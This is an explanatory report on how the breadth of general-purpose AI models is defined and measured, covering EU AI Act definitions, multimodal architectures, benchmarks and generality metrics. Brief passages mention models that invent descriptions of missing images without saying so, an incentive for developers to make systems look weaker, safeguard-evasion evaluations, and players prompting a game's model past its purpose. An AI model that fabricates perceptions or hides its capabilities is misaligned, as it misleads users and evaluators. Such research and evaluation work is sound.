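# Measuring breadth across modalities and tasks in general-purpose AI models

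## General-purpose models and why their breadth is measured

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job or a few very similar ones. Researchers measure the breadth of general-purpose models to judge how capable they are. Regulators, especially in the European Union, use breadth to decide which models legally count as general-purpose and which may pose risks to society as a whole.

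A chess program and a speech transcriber are typical narrow AI systems. The chess program turns a position into a move, the transcriber turns recorded speech into text, and neither can summarise a contract. Each has one way of succeeding, so one kind of measurement is enough to test it. The chess program can be tested by counting its wins against opponents of known strength, and the transcriber by the share of words it gets wrong.

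A frontier model, one of the most capable models of its day, has no single job of this kind. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement page for a September 2026 model, shows one model writing and testing software, filling in online forms, updating customer records, analysing scientific data and completing a US tax return. Several companies now sell models in this class. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to the public on 10 November 2026, a day after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*).

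A model can operate a computer through a fairly simple mechanism, though this may look like a different sort of ability from writing an essay. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (a short document in which the developer describes the model) describes an early version from October 2025. The model receives the user's request, a screenshot and a history of recent actions, and returns a proposed next action, such as a mouse click or typing. Other software carries out that action and takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats.

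A product that talks is not always built on one model that does everything. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, that model takes in text, images, audio and video but produces only text. Google then used it as the basis for Live Translate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* (2026) lists audio as Live Translate's input and both audio and text as its outputs. So a single-purpose product can be built on a general-purpose model. Other single-purpose products are also still available. The November 2026 list in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* includes a speech transcriber, a music generator and several video generators alongside the general model Gemini 4 Argon.

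### Models, training and prompts

Most AI models today are neural networks, which consist of layers of connected simple units. Each connection has a number called a weight. Developers feed the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output differs from the target. The finished model is, in effect, the network's structure plus the final values of its weights.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review that over 100 experts helped prepare, describes how general-purpose models are trained in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most of the model's breadth comes from this stage, because the data come from across the internet and cover a huge variety of subjects and kinds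 of writing, whereas a chess program trains only on chess.

Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of data, which changes its weights to suit a task or to make it more useful in general. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a general-purpose model trained further on a large collection of radiological images.

A prompt is the input that a user gives a trained model, such as a question, a photograph or a page of instructions with some worked examples. Unlike training, prompting does not change the model's weights. To get a model to do something new, a developer can therefore retrain it, or a user can explain the task in a prompt.

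Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation on numbers in the format that computers use for very large and very small values. Training compute does not directly measure what a model can do, but a developer can work it out from the hardware and running time without testing the model. This helps explain why EU lawmakers wrote a compute threshold into their rules.

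A benchmark measures a model's performance using a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule. For example, it might contain a thousand mathematics problems with one correct answer each, and the score would be the percentage that a model gets right. Scores are comparable across models because every model answers the same items. However, they are informative only about the kinds of tasks the items cover, which causes much of the difficulty in measuring breadth.

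A model also differs from the product that people use. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. Developers call the software around a model a scaffold when it supplies tools, memory and repeated turns, which let the model work through a long assignment instead of answering once.

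### Two definitions of "general-purpose"

Article 3 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks regardless of how its provider markets it, and can be built into a variety of other systems and applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

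High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk is one that is specific to high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale through the products that contain a model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

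Each of these definitions depends on the one before it. Lawmakers defined the middle one, high-impact capabilities, relative to the best existing models rather than a fixed level of skill, so the threshold rises as those models improve. A model could match the best models one year and fall well short of them two years later without any change to its weights.

The first definition has a different weakness, which is that its key words are undefined. The EU AI Act defines "deep fake" and "floating-point operation" but not "generality", "task" or "modality". Instead, the Act's *Recital 99*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, gives large generative models as a typical example, since they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video and so suit a wide range of tasks. A regulation amending the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial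 Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The three definitions still match the older text in the European Commission's *Article 3*.

Bengio and colleagues use a looser working definition of general-purpose AI, which covers AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. ChatGPT therefore counts as general-purpose AI itself, whereas the EU has a separate term, "general-purpose AI system", for a product that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. Unlike the EU's definition, theirs also does not require competence or make an exception for research.

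Definitions of general-purpose AI differ in how much breadth they require. Bengio and colleagues include image generators, robot controllers and models that predict the structure of biological molecules. They count the molecular models because people can adapt them to a variety of tasks, so the potential to take on new work is enough. The EU text also requires significant generality and competence across a wide range of tasks. Whether a protein model meets that standard is one of the harder questions in applying the law.

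The two documents use "systemic risk" in different senses. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that arise when widespread use of AI changes how people behave or how society works, and their main examples are effects on the labour market and on people's ability to make their own choices. In EU law, a systemic risk has to come from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

### Testing without a list of uses

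Product testing normally starts from a purpose, and the EU AI Act takes the same approach to AI systems. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents, and it defines performance as the system's ability to achieve that purpose. For example, a company that sells a transcriber for hospital dictation can test it by recording doctors dictating on a noisy ward and counting the transcription errors. Poor results on courtroom testimony would hardly matter, because the company doesn't offer the transcriber for that use.

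A general-purpose model has no such list of uses. OpenAI shows GPT-6 Astra designing a circuit board, formatting a legal document and searching for a paediatrician, but did not build it specifically for any of these tasks. Customers decide how to use the model, and they will think of many uses only after its release.

Developers respond by testing more things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long safety document, lists separate evaluations for images, health questions, made-up facts, deception in coding, and prompts meant to get around the model's safeguards, among other things. These tests still cover only a sample of possible uses. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings like this, in which developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use a system.

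So assessors look for properties that can stand in for the missing list. They reason that a model that does well on many tasks with little in common will probably also do well on a task nobody has tested. EU lawmakers apply the same idea in another recital of the EU AI Act, where they write that benchmarks for high-impact capabilities "should be strong predictors of generality".

This inference can fail. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues describe the capabilities of leading systems as "jagged" because the systems managed some very difficult tasks but failed at some easier ones. Newer models do much better on many of those tasks, but it is still true that the more jagged a model's performance, the less a sample of tasks reveals about how it will do on others.

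Regulators also want a stand-in for risk because evidence about harm arrives slowly, while models improve quickly. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may choose measures that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed. Regulators can measure breadth as soon as a model is available, but this helps with the dilemma only if breadth correlates with risk. The main argument that it does is that a fault in one widely used model can appear in every product that contains it.

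### Four properties that can come apart

A model's breadth depends mostly on four properties. Modalities are the kinds of data the model takes in or puts out. The range of tasks is how many different kinds of problem it can already solve. Adaptability is its ability to become competent at a task it was not trained for, and autonomy is how much it can do toward a goal without human help. Each property can occur largely without the others, but they are easy to conflate because the best-known models have a lot of all four.

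A model can handle many modalities but perform only a narrow range of tasks. The model in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* takes in text, images, audio and video, as Gemini 3 Pro does, and its output is richer because it produces video with sound, but its purpose is to make and edit video. A model also doesn't have to be large to handle several modalities. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemma 4 12B squeezes multimodal AI onto a laptop* describes one that handles text, images and audio on a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

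The reverse case, in which a model has one modality but can perform many tasks, is more familiar. A language model that takes in and produces only text can translate a letter, summarise a court judgment, find a bug in a program and explain a tax rule.

Protein models are adaptable despite starting with a narrow range of tasks. Developers train such a model to predict a protein's shape, which is a single, rather specialised task. But Bengio and colleagues note that the same models are useful for predicting which proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind to them, and designing small ring-shaped molecules called cyclic peptides. Conversely, a model might perform hundreds of tasks well because its training data contained many examples of each, and then do poorly at the first really new one.

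A system can be autonomous without being broad. A chess program, for example, plays a whole game without help but can do nothing else. A model with an enormous range may only answer one question at a time in a chat window. If a developer puts the same model in a scaffold with a browser and a memory, it can work on an assignment for hours without any change to its weights. Autonomy therefore depends partly on the surrounding software, which is a problem for laws that classify models. The European Commission has nonetheless said in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating it as posing systemic risk.

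The four also differ in how much work they take to establish. Anyone can look up a model's modalities on its model card. To measure range, assessors need benchmarks in many fields, and to measure adaptability, they need tasks they can be reasonably sure are new to the model. To measure autonomy, they need long assignments and must first choose a scaffold.

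## What it means for one model to work across modalities, and how it is tested

A model card lists the kinds of data a model accepts and produces. The list doesn't show how the model converts a photograph or recording into a form it can compute with, or whether a single network does all the processing. It also doesn't show how much worse the model does when the same question comes as a picture instead of a sentence, and for some models and subjects the drop is large.

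### How images and sound enter a language model

A neural network computes only with numbers, so text has to be converted first. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training, for each token in its vocabulary. The network takes in the sequence of vectors and computes how likely each possible next token is. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

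Tokenizers can split even plain text badly. In *SEAM*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) found that several models' tokenizers often split SMILES strings, which represent molecules using letters and brackets, into pieces with no chemical meaning. In a chess notation where "P" stands for a white pawn, tokenizers often merged two neighbouring pawns into a single token, "PP".

Most models cut an image into small squares called patches. An image of 400 by 400 pixels, for example, gives 625 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A second network, the visual encoder, turns the patches into vectors that represent what they show. A smaller component, the projector, then converts these vectors into the form the language model uses. *What Did Astra See?* (Eam and Skye, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the image's vectors end up in the same mathematical space as the vectors for text tokens. The language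 model can then process a paragraph and a photograph as one sequence. *Reading Images like Texts* contrasts this with human vision, which processes the parts of a scene in parallel.

Images can lose detail when a model converts them into tokens. According to IntuitionLabs, the image-reading version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash shrinks each image to roughly 800 by 800 pixels and represents it with at most 384 tokens. Each token then covers about 1,700 pixels, and a page of small print gets no more tokens than a simple photograph. Accuracy can also depend on where the image is divided into patches. Tang and colleagues tested models on diagrams of points joined by lines and found that the models reported connections that did not exist when a patch boundary ran close to a crossing.

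Models process sound in a similar way. A digital recording is a long series of measurements of air pressure. Software usually divides it into short overlapping slices and works out how strong each pitch is in each slice, and an audio encoder turns the result into vectors. How well a model interprets sound depends heavily on what its encoder was trained on. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models with encoders made for speech did much worse on other sounds, such as rain or passing traffic. Video is usually a series of still frames, sometimes with a soundtrack.

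To produce an image or a sound, a model needs extra components that convert its output into that form. Commonly, the model generates special image tokens, which a decoder turns into pixels. Alternatively, the language model writes instructions for a separate image generator. The method affects what an image shows about the model's abilities. Wen (2026), in *Pixel is All You Need*, tested a wide range of image and video generators on problems written out on the canvas, and found that their visual parts couldn't do the reasoning. The generators succeeded only when a text component had already worked out the answer for them to draw.

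### Three arrangements that look alike

When a user uploads a photograph of a restaurant bill and asks whether the total is right, at least three designs can produce the same reply, and the user cannot easily tell which one did.

In joint training, one network learns from several modalities together. According to developer reports cited by Wang and colleagues, Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models and Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Omni on huge collections of documents and conversations that mix text with images or sound.

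A developer can also start with a finished language model and add an encoder. DeepSeek V4 Flash began as a text model, and DeepSeek's *Vision* documents an experimental variant that accepts images alongside text. According to IntuitionLabs, DeepSeek made this variant by adding visual components to the text model and then training it further.

The original DeepSeek V4 Flash, a text-only model, can also answer questions about images if a program sends each image to another model and passes back a description. In Classmethod's *I tried attaching eyes and ears to DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a developer tried this with a set of plug-ins. One plug-in passed the image directly to DeepSeek, which couldn't read it. Others sent the image to a separate vision model and returned a text description to DeepSeek.

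A multimodal model is a single model that accepts or produces more than one modality. Developers can build one through joint training or by adding encoders. Passing requests between models doesn't create one, because the product handles images but DeepSeek V4 Flash still receives only text. The distinction between joint training and adding an encoder is less sharp, since a developer who keeps training the combined network on mixed data ends up with something close to a jointly trained model.

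Test scores don't show which arrangement a product uses. Huang, Zhang and colleagues used a small vision model to describe images to DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, without changing any of R1's weights. The pair beat GPT-4o, a large multimodal model, on a wide range of questions that needed both an image and outside knowledge. In *SeeingEye* (2025), a vision model with 3 billion weights and a text model with 8 billion together outperformed a single vision-language model with 32 billion. Many such questions need only a few facts from the picture, which a short description can supply, followed by a lot of reasoning. Such a pair will do worse when the answer depends on something missing from the description.

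There is some evidence that joint training helps a model perform more evenly across modalities. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on mixed data did about equally well whether the question was a sound and the answers were images or the other way round. They also looked at EchoInk-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-Omni that another team trained further on narrower data. Its average score was slightly higher than the original's (59.2% against 58.6%), but its scores varied more between modalities. This evidence is fairly weak because the models differ in many other ways and their developers haven't published most of the training data.

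### Inputs, outputs and some hard cases

Models often accept more modalities as input than they can produce as output. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, released in September 2026, accepts text, images, speech and video but produces only text, according to *MiMo-V2.6-Pro*, a page by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Gemini 3 Pro has the same imbalance. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that most commercial frontier models both accept and produce text, images and audio, but this description fits many products better than the models inside them.

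The kinds of output a model can produce limit what it can demonstrate. Burden and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that can only output a single 0 or 1, which might not be able to show any logical reasoning except on multiple-choice questions. By contrast, a model that outputs text can express almost any kind of reasoning, and EU guidance likewise treats language as the key modality.

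A transcription model only turns audio into text. It handles two modalities, so it is multimodal by the definition above, but like the video generator Gemini Omni Flash, it isn't broad.

A text-only model can draw by writing code. MIT's *Understanding the visual knowledge of language models* describes researchers who asked language models for programs that draw shapes, objects and scenes. The programs produced simple illustrations, including a row of bicycles, a glowing light bulb and a cake in the shape of a car. The models produced only text and separate software made the pictures, so this counts as a text task, not image output. The distinction may not matter to a customer who needs a diagram, and evaluators now test the skill directly. The test list in Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* includes Code2Video-AA, in which models make short product videos from 114 briefs by writing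 HTML, the language of web pages. A list of a model's output modalities can therefore understate what people can make with the model and the right software.

Images can also enter a model as text. Eam and Skye took a picture of a playing card, 100 pixels wide and 150 high, and wrote out the colour values of its pixels as a text file of about 45,000 numbers. They left out the image's dimensions. They let OpenAI's Astra read the file but not use any other tools. Astra answered that the card was probably the jack of spades, and gave the same answer when they repeated the test with an unusual width of 94 pixels. Burden and colleagues had argued that a text-only model given an audio file as raw digits would almost certainly not be able to interpret it. The Astra result shows that an image can reach a model without going through its visual encoder. It doesn't refute Burden and colleagues' argument,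 because Astra normally accepts images and may have used what it learned from them.

Wen built the opposite of the transcription model, a set of models that take in and produce only images and never process text tokens. They read a question from the picture, write intermediate steps on the canvas frame by frame, and then write the answer. Larger versions did predictably better, as with language models. The same model could reason about both writing and pictures, although a specification sheet would list images as its only modality.

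The number of modalities a model handles depends partly on whether one counts file formats or kinds of content. For example, a screenshot of a paragraph is an image by format but text by content. Similarly, protein and DNA sequences are written as strings of letters, but researchers usually treat them as separate modalities.

### Questions that need a picture

The most widely used tests of image understanding use exam questions. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains about 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects, from art to engineering, with images such as charts, maps, diagrams and chemical structures. Human experts scored between 76.2% and 88.6%.

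Some of the questions could be answered without the image. In one, a cartoon shows a figure representing the Grange, and the test-taker must pick the group that supported it most strongly. A text-only model correctly chose western farmers, using background knowledge of the Grange. Another question requires identifying the five stages of a viral infection labelled in a figure. The model responded that it had no image, then picked the option that listed the stages in their usual order.

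In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to remove MMMU questions that models could answer without seeing the image. They gave the original questions to four text-only models, ten times each, and dropped every question that at least three of the models got right more than five times. They then drew 60 of the remaining questions per subject and raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten, which makes guessing harder. Human reviewers removed another 70 questions, leaving 1,730. The team also made a second version of each question, a screenshot or photograph containing both the text and the picture. GPT-4o scored 64.7% with four options, 54.0% with ten, and 49.7% when the question was inside the image. Yue and colleagues didn't test people on the harder versions, but estimated from the original human results that experts would score between 73.0% and 85.4%.

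MMMU-Pro is now saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% each. Vals AI, another testing firm, uses the easier four-option version. On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led its list with 90.64%, slightly above the 88.6% scored by the best human experts. The top sixteen models on that list all scored between 87.4% and 90.7%, with a margin of error of about one point. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

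A high score on a visual benchmark shows visual understanding only if the model needed the images, which researchers can check by removing them. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 this way on MMMU-Pro with four answer options per question. Without any images, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 858 of the 1,730 questions right, GPT-5.1 got 829 and Gemini 3 Pro got 772. Random guessing would get about 433. Across six image and video benchmarks, the four models tested kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy without the images.

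The models mostly didn't mention that the images were missing, but described images that didn't exist and reasoned from the descriptions. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it did worse on most kinds of question. They infer that a model which behaves as if it has an image can use hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. Benchmark designers often have models guess in order to remove questions that can be answered without the image. If the inference is right, this method will miss some of those questions. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, still without images, it beat all the frontier models they compared it with and scored over ten points higher than radiologists.

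Asadi and colleagues then removed every MMMU-Pro question that any of the three models had answered correctly without its image, which left 428 questions, a quarter of the test. That figure makes the benchmark look worse than it is, because luck alone accounts for a large part of the loss. With four options per question, at least one of three models guessing at random would be right on 58% of questions. On the remaining questions, the models scored between 67% and 73% with the images, so they were clearly using them. The result for MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, was much worse. After the same procedure, the three models scored between 15% and 23% with the images, while random guessing among the five options would score 20%.

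How often models answer without an image also varies between sets of questions. *Seeing Is Solving* describes a test of six models on 376 school mathematics problems whose figures contain information missing from the text. Without the figures, the models overwhelmingly refused to answer. The best reasoning models solved a little over half the problems when given the figures. Benchmark designers can therefore avoid much of this problem by choosing questions that can't be answered from the text alone.

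Newer tests do this and are also harder. VIALS has 161 tasks based on scientific images, such as finding a numbered spot on a gel and estimating the mass of the protein in it. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) counts a task only if a model gets it right in all three attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon led in early November with 64%. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi scored 45% and GPT-6 Astra 63%, because Kimi's answers varied more between attempts.

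Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind test with 200 tasks from ten industries. Models work from material such as architectural drawings and clinical scans to produce a report, a spreadsheet or a marked-up image. Another AI model grades each result against about 70 criteria written by experts. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 57% on the harder criteria, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 54%. Neither this test nor VIALS is saturated. Both let models run code and inspect images with tools, so the scores reflect the scaffold as well as the model's own vision. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, solved the gel task by enlarging the picture to four times its width and height and reading the answer from the enlarged copy.

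Tests of image and video output are less developed. One test, MMGR, checks whether a generated image or video obeys the rules of a problem, including whether the intermediate frames are valid steps toward the solution. 杨 (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *研究人员提出MMGR基准，用以测试多模态模型的推理能力*, that video generators did best on everyday physics and poorly on sudoku and mathematics, although their output looked good. This fits Wen's finding that the drawing parts of such models can't do symbolic reasoning.

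### The same question as text, image and sound

Exam questions can't show whether a model is better with text or with images, because the text questions and the image questions differ. SEAM avoids this problem by using four subjects that each have a standard text notation and a standard visual one. A chess position can be a line of letters and digits or a picture of the board. A molecule can be a SMILES string or a structural diagram. A tune can be ABC notation, which writes notes as letters, or sheet music. A network of connected points can be a table of zeros and ones or a drawing. Tang and colleagues wrote 3,200 four-option questions, 800 per subject, and gave each one to 21 models as text, as an image and as both. They compared the models with one another and with chance, but not with people.

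These are the results for GPT-5, one of the strongest models available when they ran the test in 2025:

| Subject | Text only | Image only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0% | 74.6% | 73.4% |
| Chemistry | 91.0% | 75.8% | 93.3% |
| Music | 80.6% | 34.3% | 76.4% |
| Graph theory (networks of points) | 79.1% | 68.4% | 99.9% |

In music, GPT-5 answered about 645 of the 800 questions correctly from the letters and about 274 from the sheet music. Guessing would get 200. The tunes and questions were the same in both formats, so GPT-5 evidently knew enough about music to answer most of them, but couldn't when it had to read the notes from a staff. Poor image quality probably doesn't explain the gaps between text and images in general, because scores moved by about three points at most when Tang and colleagues changed the resolution, removed the colour or turned the images upside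 down.

Counting the input modalities on a model's specification sheet gives only an upper limit on how many the model can use well. GPT-5's sheet lists text and images, as would the sheet of a model that reads sheet music perfectly. How well a model uses a modality can also depend on the subject. GPT-5, for example, did slightly better with pictures of chessboards than with chess notation. To make a meaningful count, an assessor would have to set a minimum score and test each modality in several subjects.

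Burden and colleagues propose a more lenient rule for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, under which a model counts as competent in a given kind of thinking if it is competent in one modality. GPT-5 could then get full credit for reasoning about music based on its text score alone. This makes sense if the aim is to find out whether the model can reason, but someone who wants to know whether it can read scanned sheet music needs its result on images.

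The cause of the gaps is less clear. Tang and colleagues suspected that models do worse on chess notation because it is tokenized badly, so they reran the chess questions on one open model with every piece as its own token. Its score barely changed, from 54.2% to 54.0%. They suggest that the better tokens helped, but that the model's unfamiliarity with them cancelled out the gain. That is possible, but a simpler possibility is that tokenization wasn't the main problem.

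SEAM also measures how often a model gives the same answer to the text and image versions of a question, whether or not the answer is right. GPT-5 did so 62.7% of the time, less than ten points above the 53.2% expected by chance. Overall, it got 80.4% right from text and 63.2% right from images, so if its answers to the two versions were unrelated, both would be right on 0.804 × 0.632, or 50.8%, of the questions, and both would be the same wrong option on 0.196 × 0.368 ÷ 3, or 2.4%. A model that worked out the same underlying position or molecule from either notation would give matching answers much more often.

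XModBench, by Wang and colleagues, adds sound. It has 10,220 multiple-choice questions, each in six versions (61,320 in all), with the question in one modality and the answer options in another. For example, a silent video might show a tennis player hitting the ball three times, and the model has to choose the audio clip with three hits, or the text "3 times". The questions cover recognising things, space, time, language and general knowledge. When the researchers left out the part the question was about, accuracy fell to 25.1%, about what guessing would give with four options, so XModBench passes the check on which MMMU-Pro did badly.

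People scored 91.5% on average, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 70.6%. It got 88.6%, close to the human level, when the question contained an image and the answers were text. When the answers were sounds instead, its score fell to 60.8%. With images as the answer options, replacing text with sound in the question lowered the score from 79.8% to 58.9%. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the sound of a didgeridoo when the options were words but failed to pick out the picture of one.

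Neither test was saturated in these 2025 results. The leading models have changed several times since then, so the figures are better evidence that a model that supports several modalities can have such gaps than of how large the gaps are in the newest models.

### Whether one modality helps another

A model that handles four modalities may have four separate skills, or it may be better at each modality because it has learned the others, just as a person who has seen many dogs may better understand a written description of one. Researchers call this second possibility synergy, and it is harder to test than accuracy.

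One approach is to give a model the same information in two forms at once. The right-hand column of the GPT-5 results shows that the effect varied widely by subject. In graph theory, GPT-5 got almost everything right with both the table and the drawing, far more than with either alone. In music, adding the sheet music to the letters lowered its score by four points. Adding the drawing to the table in graph theory lowered the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, from 73.9% to 47.3%. Wang and colleagues found the same inconsistency with sound and images. Adding sound to the image raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about one point and lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's by five.

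These comparisons test only whether a finished model can combine two inputs. General-Level is meant to grade whether learning one modality in training made a model better at another. Hao Fei and colleagues published it in 2025 with a benchmark, General-Bench, of over 700 tasks and about 325,800 test items. The scheme sorts models into five levels. A specialist in one kind of task is at level 1, and a model that handles several modalities reaches level 2, where its score is an average. From level 3 on, a model gets credit for a task only if it does at least as well as the best specialist model on that task. Level 4 requires this in both understanding and generating content, and level 5 requires it in language tasks too. Because the comparison is with specialist models, the scheme needs no human baseline. Fei and colleagues tested over 100 models, and none reached level 5.

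The scheme assumes that if a generalist beats a specialist despite dividing its training among many tasks, the other tasks must have helped. But the generalist may also win because it is bigger, newer or trained on more data. The results also change whenever someone builds a better specialist, even if the generalist stays the same. A more direct test would be to train the same network twice, with and without images, and compare the two on text. For a frontier model, that would mean paying for a second training run.

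## What counts as a distinct task, and how a wide range of them is measured

A task is a kind of problem with its own way of telling success from failure. This definition separates translation from finding bugs in code, but it doesn't settle how finely to divide each one. Translating between any two of 100 languages could count as one task or as 9,900, one for each pairing of source and target language, and each pairing could be divided again into contracts, poems and film subtitles. A raw count of a model's tasks therefore depends heavily on who drew up the list.

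Existing lists differ widely in how finely they divide tasks. O*NET, a US database of occupations, contains about 19,500 task statements but also groups work into about 300 broader activities, so a system that could do everything in it would have about 19,500 tasks or 300, depending on which list is used. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) point out in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* that the longer list counts "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks. The test collection in the ADeLe Team's *ADeLe v1.0* has 63 tasks. Seven of these are branches of mathematics from one benchmark, including algebra and number theory, while all the law questions from another benchmark count as a single task.

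What counts as a distinct task matters in law because the EU definition of general-purpose AI requires a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies found an earlier draft of that definition hard to apply. In a 2022 survey cited by Uuk and colleagues, 45% of EU start-ups considered their systems general-purpose under the draft, and another 13% weren't sure.

### Four ways to decide

While EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, Uuk and colleagues assessed four ways to decide whether a system is general-purpose: quantity, performance, adaptability and emergence.

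A quantity criterion counts the tasks a system can perform. Under one proposal, the EU would keep an official list of tasks, and a system would be general-purpose if people could reasonably expect it to perform, for example, ten of them without substantial modification. Someone would have to keep removing overlapping tasks from the list and adding those that new products create. With a threshold of ten, a developer could also avoid regulation by limiting a system to nine listed tasks.

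Counting tasks also ignores how well a system does them. A rudimentary autocomplete program could in principle finish a complex report, but badly. Measuring performance addresses this but requires agreement on a benchmark and a passing score for every task. Many benchmarks go unused, and some are misleading measures of their target. Developers would also have a reason to make their systems look worse than they are.

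A test of adaptability would exclude a facial recognition system, which needs a picture of a face and has few other uses, and include a system that can learn to classify new kinds of object. Uuk and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on the language model GPT-3. The game had only one purpose, but players found prompts that gave them access to the rest of GPT-3's abilities. The test's weakness is that some systems without a fixed purpose can't adapt in this way, and others can adapt only to certain kinds of task.

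Emergence is the appearance of new abilities as developers increase a model's size, training data or compute. A model with one billion weights may fail at a task that a model of the same design with 100 billion can do. Observing this is good evidence of generality, but researchers can't reliably predict it, and not having seen it proves little. A regulator with only one model to examine couldn't observe it.

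Uuk and colleagues suggest that a system should count as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any of the four approaches, although they think the approaches work best together. Under this rule, most cases depend on the loosest threshold. The rule also doesn't settle how to count distinct tasks, because all four approaches are about such tasks: how many a system can do, how well it does them, how easily it learns more, and whether more appear as it grows.

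### Capability and generality

A total score doesn't show how broad a model's abilities are, even if the list of tasks is perfect. Suppose a test has 100 questions covering five fields, including law, at five levels of difficulty, with four questions for each combination. A model that correctly answers only the easiest questions in every field would get 20 right, and so would a model that correctly answers every law question and nothing else.

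Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, noted that organisers of AI benchmarks and competitions were including more and more kinds of task to discourage specialisation, but that it was unclear whether the best performers were also the most general. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) separates capability, which is how much difficulty an agent can handle, from generality, which is how its successes are distributed over difficulty. A total score mixes the two. An agent is general to the extent that it solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty.

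A simple version in symbols uses p(h), the share of questions at difficulty level h that a model gets right. With five levels, capability is

C = p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + p(4) + p(5)

and the spread of the model's successes is

S = √[p(1) + 3p(2) + 5p(3) + 7p(4) + 9p(5) − C²].

Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread, so a smaller spread means more generality. If a model answers everything up to some level in each field and nothing above it, C is the average of those levels across fields and S is their standard deviation.

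The broad but shallow model has p(1) = 1 and gets nothing right at higher levels, so C = 1, S = 0 and its generality is unlimited. The legal specialist gets a fifth of the questions right at every level. Its C is also 1, but its S is √(5 − 1) = 2, so its generality is 0.5.

A model that could answer only trivial questions would have maximum generality in this sense, so generality alone can be worthless. The EU definition avoids this problem by also requiring competence. A more practical problem is that each level has to be equally difficult in every field. If the level 3 law questions are harder than the level 3 chemistry questions, a model that is equally capable in both fields will appear weaker in law.

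### Abilities instead of tasks

In their framework for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Burden and colleagues replace tasks with a short list of abilities that many tasks share. They treat consistent competence across those abilities as evidence that a model can perform a wide range of tasks. Counting translation as one task or as 9,900 then doesn't affect the result, because every version draws on much the same abilities. They acknowledge that a regulator could reach the same result by counting specific problems, if it defined "wide range" to match.

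Their starting point is a list of 14 abilities, which expands on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. That theory puts one general factor at the top, ten broad abilities below it and over 70 narrow ones at the bottom. Its critics object that it relies too much on statistical analysis of test scores and leaves out things like creativity and practical problem solving. Burden and colleagues use it as inspiration and keep four of the 14 abilities:

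| Ability | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Attention and search | Focusing on relevant information and finding items that meet given criteria |
| Comprehension and compositional expression | Understanding meaning in language or other forms, and producing ideas or stories |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Generalising from examples and learning from instructions or demonstrations |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | Working with numbers and applying rules to draw conclusions |

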